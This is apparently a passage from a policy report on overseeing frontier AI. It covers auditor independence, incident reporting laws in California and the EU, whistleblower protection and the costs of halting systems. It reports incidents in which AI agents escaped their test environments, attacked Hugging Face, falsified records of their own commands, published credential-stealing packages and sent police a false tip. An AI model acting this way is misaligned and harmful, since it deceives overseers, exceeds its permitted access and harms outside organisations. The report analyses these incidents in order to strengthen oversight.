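- It may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a significant part in the subject of the audit as an employee of the company.
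- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. The legislature dropped this, so an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job there within days. Licensed accountants are exempt from the list if they follow their profession's standards, which include rules on independence and competence. This avoids duplicate rules, but the accounting profession has far more experience with financial accounts than with neural networks.

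AB 1405 is strongest on what the audit report must contain. The report must set out the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as they fall within that scope. Where appropriate, the auditor also describes measures that would reasonably fix each fault. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. This is a good defence against false assurance, because the report will show if the company refused access. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it or fix the faults it describes.

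Auditors can also apply for the state's credential as independent verification organizations. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. The company may pay the auditor the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a credential for problems such as false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

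Starting one year after they get the credential, these organizations must send the agency and the legislature annual reports on their methods, governance and funding. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted report for five years. The reports don't have to include audit findings. A developer's main legal reason to hire such an organization is that a court may treat the audit as relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues.

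Cost is a common objection to compulsory audits, and SB 813 tries to reduce the cost by directing the agency to accept work done for similar requirements where it can. Mondaq expects this to save money for companies that already have audits under international or accounting standards. The danger is that a company will present an audit of its paperwork as evidence about its model. The large developers that need an audit in Illinois can afford the fee, but they will probably have more trouble finding skilled auditors.

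### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Until the Illinois duty begins, outside reviews of American frontier developers depend largely on invitations from the developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, are among the most informative. METR checks the company's reasoning and evidence, a narrower task than auditing the company.

In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it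 could speed up other developers.

METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is good evidence that its reviews are more than a formality. However, the redactions leave readers with METR's estimate but without most of the best evidence for it, and the reasons for them are harder to assess. Helping competitors go faster could make everyone less safe, as Anthropic suggests, but Anthropic would also lose its lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

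METR's own staff acknowledge the limits of working by invitation. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. Auditors face this pressure even when the labs don't pay them, because they can't do evaluations without access.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

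The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must have an annual environmental audit. Normally the factory chooses the auditor and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system, and the other had four changes:

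- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate technical team went back to some factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were inventing them. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to using more honest firms.

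The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is an unusually strong result for research on audits, because it shows a reduction in the harm that audits are supposed to prevent as well as more truthful reports. The reduction probably depended on the regulator's power to close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Without those powers, truthful reports might have changed much less.

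Because the trial introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the central fund, for example, would be guessing that payment mattered more than the repeat visits.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of creating audit duties that nobody enforces. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to change a tool with a low one.

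In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The others may not all have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt.

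The figures describe the law's first months, but a later review by the New York State Comptroller suggests that enforcement still fell short. In December 2025 the comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

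Waiting for complaints was bound to work badly, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else. The patients in the hospital's queue rarely know these things either.

### A market with few auditors and few clients

Frontier developers should find it harder than New York's employers to avoid an audit unnoticed, because the Illinois audit duty covers very few companies. Enforcement still matters, since someone in the attorney general's office has to read the reports. It matters more for AI products in hospitals and workplaces, which are as numerous as New York's employers and as hard to monitor.

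Auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit is probably stronger in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. An auditor who offended one factory there had hundreds of other possible clients, but an AI auditor who offends one frontier developer may lose a large part of the market. The few people with the right skills have often worked for a developer or hope to. Longer bans on moving between auditors and developers would protect independence but shrink an already small profession. One compromise would restore the 12-month ban that California dropped, but only for people who lead an audit.

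According to CalMatters, the experts who advised Governor Newsom in November 2026 want California to go beyond a register by licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. They also suggest that the state consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own. This resembles the first change in Gujarat. Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. If companies can choose how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would discourage the longer, more expensive audits that are most likely to find something.

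State assignment of auditors would work less well than it did in Gujarat. With perhaps three qualified auditors, the same one would soon return to the same developer, and a conflict of interest might rule out another. But even a random draw among three means that an auditor can't lose the next job by displeasing the client. Paying auditors from a central fund would help too, although METR's experience suggests that developers' control over access matters as much as their control over fees. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor with no legal right of access would still have to keep the developer happy.

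Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second AI auditor can rerun the same tests if the developer has kept the same version of the model. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, and rewarding them for agreeing would encourage them to copy each other. A regulator could instead plant a known fault in a copy of a model and see which auditors find it. This would test auditors' skill better than their honesty, because an auditor who knows the regulator is watching has no reason to hide the fault.

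State officials could abuse the power to choose auditors as easily as companies can. An official might send a sympathetic auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a company that had criticised the governor. A random draw from all licensed auditors without a conflict of interest would prevent this, and a regulator in Gujarat has already run such a draw.

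## Reporting incidents and investigating them

An auditor might visit the hospital once a year, but a nurse could see the triage model give a patient the wrong priority on any night. If she reports the error, other hospitals with the same model can watch for it, the developer can correct it, and regulators can check whether their rules cover what goes wrong in practice. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also expect that developers who must disclose their safety results will be less tempted to put speed ahead of safety.

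A reporting rule must specify which events to report, who reports them, to whom and how quickly, who may read the report, how the reporter is protected, and what the recipient must do next. In the hospital, a nurse might have to tell the patient-safety office by the end of her shift about any patient placed dangerously low in the queue. The office would keep her name from her managers, and nobody could discipline her for an honest report. Within two days, the office would send the details, without patients' names, to the developer and the health regulator. The regulator would have ten days to decide whether to warn other hospitals, and would also have to reply to the nurse.

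### Who should receive reports, and who should make them

Some reporting systems are meant to help people learn from failures, and others to hold someone accountable for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine American industries and finds that few systems do both. The threat of a fine discourages engineers from reporting failures, but a promise never to fine anyone gives companies one less reason to be careful.

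Regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems. Agencies with no power to punish tend to run the voluntary ones, and people may trust these agencies more for that reason. Regulators can also have a motive to discourage reports, since a long list of incidents makes them look bad at their job.

Developers hold most of the evidence about AI incidents, but victims sometimes notice them first, as Hugging Face did in July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into. A reporting duty on developers alone would miss some of what these other groups know. Wei and Heim's comparison of industries also covers pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all contribute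 information.

A developer that has published a model's weights may know nothing about an incident when people run the model on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The worm used publicly available models to change its strategy as it spread. Only the victims or outside researchers could report an attack like that.

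### Triggers and deadlines

| Law or proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did it apply to the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force, but officials said the attack fell below the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
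| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Arguably |
| EU code of practice for those models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Arguably; OpenAI has signed it |
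| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No, but it is the article for systems like hospital triage |
| California's November 2026 proposal | A longer list that includes loss of control | 48 hours | No, it needs legislation |

The code of practice is voluntary. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

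No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, September 2026). In October, a new White House task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). But developers who don't comply can be fined only if a law authorizes it.

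A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner. During a test in July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a post on a commentary blog. That report would have met a 15-day deadline. Under a 48-hour deadline, the police would have heard a week earlier, but still about two months after the tip. They complained about the delays in both detecting the tip and reporting it.

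Such a deadline can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it doesn't have to report those it never discovers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) therefore wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

### The July attack under California law

SB 53 applies only to frontier models, so the first step is to establish whether the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack was one. According to LawAI, public data doesn't confirm whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. If it was a frontier model, the attack would still have to fit one of four categories in the text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces:

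- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** The attack injured nobody.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the law has in mind. But a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $100 million in computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested is a tenth of that.
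- **Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
- **Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.** This comes closest, since some agents falsified records of their own commands. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

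A developer could argue either side of that last condition. The falsified records investigators found were small experiments, but hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company. LawAI thinks no developer can make this judgement with confidence, and a developer in doubt has an obvious reason to decide that it needn't report. California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake.

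Even a qualifying report would have given the state little information. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may send an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

### The July attack under EU law

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The triage model case, in which a patient had a heart attack in the waiting room, would fall under the first category. Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure, and no public information points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights, so LawAI considers property the only plausible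 category for the July attack.

But "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The definition dates from a draft that covered only AI systems with a specific purpose. When legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, they made those rules depend on the old definition without adapting it.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines, which treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. These include breaches by a model as well as attacks on one, such as theft of its weights. One of the Commission's examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice also requires a report when a model directly or indirectly leads to a serious breach. LawAI finds several signs that this breach was serious, including the number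 of agents and the fact that they got around the barriers meant to isolate them.

This reading is persuasive, because a regulator responsible for the risks of powerful models needs to know when those models attack someone. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a judge might reasonably hold that a cyberattack that causes no physical damage does not harm property.

The Act covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI never meant to sell the unreleased research model. LawAI argues that the Act still covers the attack through GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An incident counts even if the model led to it only indirectly, and a report that left out the research model would omit the main attacker. Some of the agents' misbehaviour came before the release and so may fall outside the Act, though some legal writers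 argue that a model intended for the EU must comply from the start of its development.

Only about one agent in twenty ran on Sol. If OpenAI had used the research model alone, the legal case for a report would have been much weaker, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been nearly the same.

OpenAI notified the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. That doesn't prove OpenAI was legally required to report, since a company may do so out of caution or to stay on good terms with a regulator.

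### The RubyGems and Australian incidents

In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Sol was not on the market in May, so the argument that works for July would apply here only if another released model had taken part. It's also uncertain whether an attempted theft counts as a "breach".

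In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal that publishes Medicare statistics and read files that weren't public. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office. According to the commentary blog AI Central, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government, but a blog is weak evidence for such an exact figure.

Both incidents probably fall below California's threshold too, since neither is known to have injured anyone or caused damage close to the scale the law requires. LawAI suspects that OpenAI's silence about RubyGems is at least partly due to uncertainty over what European law covers. If so, clearer definitions would help, but a company that wanted to disclose as little as possible would also have stayed silent.

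The Australian case also shows an omission in the rules. SB 53 and Article 55 require reports to public authorities, but neither requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. That organisation can change its passwords and look for stolen files, so the developer should tell it first, within hours if possible.

### Near misses

Most safety incidents cause no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A regulator that hears only about disasters therefore learns slowly, and only after prevention has failed.

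Since October the US government has had a definition that covers near misses, though only in voluntary guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains two terms that three federal agencies published. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits or security measures its operator imposed. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Nobody outside the company has to be harmed for an event to count. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, because those call for a different remedy.

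The July attack is a control incident by this definition, and the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet in May most likely is too. The definition also covers unusual cases that other laws would miss. An Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form found the real form online when the copy failed to load, and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

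If there are 300 near misses for every harmful event, a regulator that receives ten reports of harm could also receive 3,000 reports of near misses. Wei and Heim warn that very low thresholds can overwhelm a reporting system, especially with product complaints unrelated to safety. Overlapping duties make this worse. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. A workable rule could require a prompt report when an AI agent escapes its test environment and a monthly summary, in a standard format, of minor lapses.

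### Repairing California's law

Under LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53, reporting would depend mostly on observable events rather than guesswork. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so the developer would not have to calculate how many computing operations went into a model before deciding whether to report an incident.

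These rules could have made a difference to the attack on Hugging Face in July, if the state had acted on the report. An OpenAI team knew around 26 May that agents had reached the internet. The present 15-day deadline would have required a report by around 10 June, a month before the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a 48-hour deadline recommended by the governor's experts, which would have required the report by the end of May.

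The words "circumvention of its developer's controls" need a limit, though. Coding agents often work around small restrictions, such as an instruction not to edit a certain folder, and a developer running millions of tasks could report more such cases than the state could review. The federal definition includes the word "significant", which is vague but probably necessary. The state could clarify it with examples and add more as reports came in.

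LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. It argues that this requirement is clear enough because it depends on the developer's own opinion. But a developer could claim that it never formed that opinion, so the requirement would mainly work on developers already willing to report.

OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not cover the visa applications, or perhaps most of the RubyGems flood, so it is a poor basis for a general definition.

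Companies exploit gaps like these. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

### What aviation shows about protecting reporters

The usual model for protected reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

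The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It regularly produces warnings about hazards and has revealed information that no other source had. This record is good evidence that people will report their mistakes when they trust the recipient. It doesn't show how many crashes the system prevented, because aircraft and training also improved over the same period.

A railway version of the system has done much worse, although NASA runs it too. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. Having an impartial body receive the reports is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

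AI developers may behave more like the railways. They compete fiercely and already hold back details of their models and training data. AI workers also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Hoefer identifies lawsuits as another obstacle, because a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which somebody suing the company could use as evidence. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

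Protection could also make companies less careful. Compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies that feared enforcement took more care. Full immunity for AI developers could remove that incentive. A company might even run a dangerous test knowing that prompt reporting would protect it.

Aviation's exceptions suggest a reasonable compromise, which is to protect reports of near misses but keep the ordinary consequences once somebody suffers harm. Under this rule, if OpenAI had promptly reported its agents' use of the internet in May, nobody could have used that report to fine it, but the attack in July would have had no protection. The protection should cover only the report and not the logs behind it, or a company could prevent its worst evidence from being used against it by reporting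 it. It should also depend on the company keeping those logs, because some firms deliberately document less when they expect a lawsuit.

GovAI recommends piloting such a safe harbour, which is sensible given how differently the air and rail systems turned out. The EU's code of practice offers less protection. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be penalised. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

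### Whistleblowers

When a company decides that an incident isn't reportable, its own staff may be the only people who can contradict it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

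However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. It now covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The on-call staff who saw the agents' messages in June might qualify, but a researcher who came across them while training a model might not. Employees outside the group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations.

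The high threshold for reporting also weakens protection for whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that the law's duties are binding, so an employee who reports a breach of them has protection. But if the law doesn't require a company to report an incident, failing to report it isn't a breach. An OpenAI employee who had gone to the attorney general in May would have needed other grounds for protection, such as a breach of the company's own safety framework, a computer crime, or a danger great enough to threaten more than 50 people. Few employees would risk their careers on those grounds without a lawyer. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would therefore help whistleblowers as well as regulators.

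The law's special protection also covers only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or victims, so it would not apply to an engineer who called Hugging Face to warn it. California's experts want to extend coverage to contractors and former employees, which matters because outside firms do much of the industry's testing. A right to warn the victim of an ongoing attack would also be useful.

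### From a report to an investigation

A report is only useful if someone follows it up. OpenAI's staff did little with the warnings in May and June, and a state office could do just as little with a report. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send, but the law doesn't authorise it to order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation either, according to GovAI.

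LawAI would let the California office compel records and testimony, require a developer to answer specific questions, examine the systems with help from outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years. With these powers, investigators could have asked OpenAI's staff why they let the test continue on 27 June, a question the July inquiry's terms did not allow. GovAI would reserve compulsory independent investigations for the most serious incidents and near misses. Some limit is unavoidable because there are too few qualified people.

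Investigators usually learn more if they don't also impose penalties. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, and it lets outside experts and interested parties take part. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they get access to what investigators learn. In California, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so the state's Office of Emergency Services could investigate without acting as prosecutor. For that to work, the law would need to specify how much of a compelled interview the attorney general may use.

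Investigators also face companies that technically comply but disclose as little as possible. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some sent regulators misleading answers and denied that problems were related to safety. One later voluntarily recalled its cars for the same defects it had denied. Companies would find it harder to evade investigators if the investigators had the power to examine an AI system directly, rather than only to ask questions about it.

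Other developers need to hear the results quickly. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, developers soon found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms, according to Matias and Zhang. For example, Anthropic announced that its models had broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations. A confidential alert from a regulator might have prompted the same search in June. SB 53 doesn't let officials share incident reports with other developers. LawAI proposes changing this so that officials could warn any company exposed to the same weakness.

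Officials should also have to tell the person who made a report what they did about it or, if they did nothing, why. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort and prioritise incoming reports among the choices California still faces in putting SB 53 into practice. From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could leave out the attack on Hugging Face unless developers have reported more than the law requires.

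## Stopping or restricting a system

After a nurse reports that the triage model put a patient with a heart attack in the middle of the queue, somebody has to decide what the model may do during the investigation. The hospital could switch it off, have a nurse confirm every placement, sort patients with chest pain by hand, or go back to last year's version.

### From refusing one action to halting training

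The table runs from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The times are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

| Intervention | Who can do it today | How fast | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a single action | Software that checks each action, or a person who must approve it | Milliseconds for software, minutes for a person | One task |
| Withdraw a permission, such as internet access | Whoever runs the system or issued its passwords | Minutes | Every task that needs the permission |
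| Limit who may use the system | Developer or deployer; in the US, the Commerce Department for foreign users | Hours | The excluded users' work |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer, or a deployer that kept the old version | Minutes to hours | Anything built around the new version |
| Pause deployment | Developer or deployer; a court | Minutes for staff, days or weeks for a court | Every service that uses the model |
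| Recall the model | Developer, for copies it controls; the European Commission can require it | Hours for those copies; downloaded copies may run forever | The same services, perhaps permanently |
| Halt training | Developer | Hours to days | Work on the next model |

An operator should normally choose the mildest measure that removes the danger, but to do that it must know what is going wrong. The hospital can send only older women with chest pain to a nurse if it knows that the model judges everyone else correctly. In the first hour it usually doesn't know, so it makes sense to stop the model completely and ease the restrictions as it learns more. OpenAI did the opposite in July, when it started with repairs and halted all training and use of the research model 20 days later.

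Going back to an earlier version is fast only if somebody has saved that version and checked that it still runs. The earlier version may also have the same fault, or a security flaw that the new version fixed. Halting training is the most drastic measure in the table, but developers can recover from a short halt fairly easily. They save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so they lose computing time but little of the work.

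### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose stopping a system costs *C* and would prevent a harm costing *H* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. Leaving the system on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so stopping it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *C* is $50 million and *H* is $10 billion, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.5%.

At exactly that threshold, 199 of every 200 stops would prevent nothing. The 200 stops would together cost $10 billion, as much as the one disaster they prevented.

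A stop rarely prevents all of the harm. If this one would prevent only half of it, the threshold doubles to 1%. Delay also raises the threshold. If the danger is spread evenly over ten days and the order takes four days to arrive, only 60% of the harm is still preventable, and the threshold rises to about 0.83%. The case for acting was therefore strongest on the first day, but this doesn't mean slow officials should be more reluctant to act in general.

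When it is right to wait for better evidence, the operator can still pause the system in the meantime. Suppose investigators need one day to find out for certain whether the danger is real, and pausing for that day costs $2 million. A tenth of the danger falls on that day, so the pause avoids an expected loss of *p* × $1 billion and is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.2%. An operator who puts the probability at 0.3% should therefore pause and investigate, even though a $50 million stop would be too expensive at that probability.

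Irreversible harm, such as deaths or the theft of a model's weights, lowers the threshold. If people regard such a loss as ten times as bad as a wrecked computer network, which its owners can rebuild, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Choosing the multiplier is partly a moral judgement. Stopping a system can also do permanent damage, which *C* has to include. For example, if hospital staff have forgotten how to sort patients by hand, someone may die while the model is off.

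*p* is usually the least reliable number. Suppose staff think there is an 80% chance that the true probability is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The most likely value, 0.1%, is well below the threshold, but the average, 0.68%, is above it, so they should stop the system. People who act on the most likely value will tend to leave systems running too long.

Whoever decides whether to stop a system may also face different costs from everyone else. A developer would bear the whole $50 million cost of a stop. If it expected to pay for only 5% of the damage from a disaster, it would stop the system only when the chance of disaster exceeded 10%, which is twenty times the right threshold for the public.

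### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

These problems are a good reason to choose the trigger before an emergency. For example, a rule could require pausing any sealed test once an agent gains internet access. The people writing the rule could debate *C*, *H* and *p* beforehand, and the person on call would only have to establish whether the agent had reached the internet. That rule would have paused OpenAI's test in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

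A trigger also protects the person who acts on it. If 199 in 200 stops are false alarms, an engineer who orders them on personal judgement will soon have a reputation for panicking, and the next engineer will hesitate to order one.

Some fixed triggers will go off over trivial events, and none will cover a danger that nobody imagined. Staff should therefore be free to stop a system even when no trigger has gone off, but they should need someone else's agreement to keep it running after a trigger has gone off.

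### Legal powers to order a stop

Among the main AI laws, the EU AI Act contains the broadest power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

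The Commission works through its AI Office, which can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. The Commission can require measures against such a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This procedure suits a model with a lasting fault better than an attack in progress. The power took effect in August 2026, so by December there were at most four months of practice to judge it by.

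Once the duties for high-risk systems such as hospital triage take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output and safely stop the system with a stop button or something similar.

Having a stop button doesn't ensure that anyone will know when to press it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly involves policy or detecting and remedying failures. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some means of control. A person "in the loop" may provide neither. For example, a nurse who has four seconds to approve each placement can't review it properly, and her presence can make the process look safer than it is.

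Manheim and Homewood conclude that effective oversight requires people who understand the system and can detect its failures. Some systems, such as the electronics that control an engine's fuel injectors, also work too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers give those electronics strict automatic limits, which work because the engineers know nearly every condition the system might encounter. Nobody knows every condition a general-purpose agent might encounter, even approximately. Automatic limits on its permissions are still worth having, but they can't prevent every harmful use of a permission it needs.

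Courts can order a stop without any special AI law. A US judge considering a preliminary injunction asks whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would be hurt more, and what the public interest requires. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without notice to the other side normally lapses after 14 days. But someone with a legal claim has to know about the danger first. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI four months after the attack.

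### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline, although it has no law written for that purpose. Thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* records Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used its powers over exports to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

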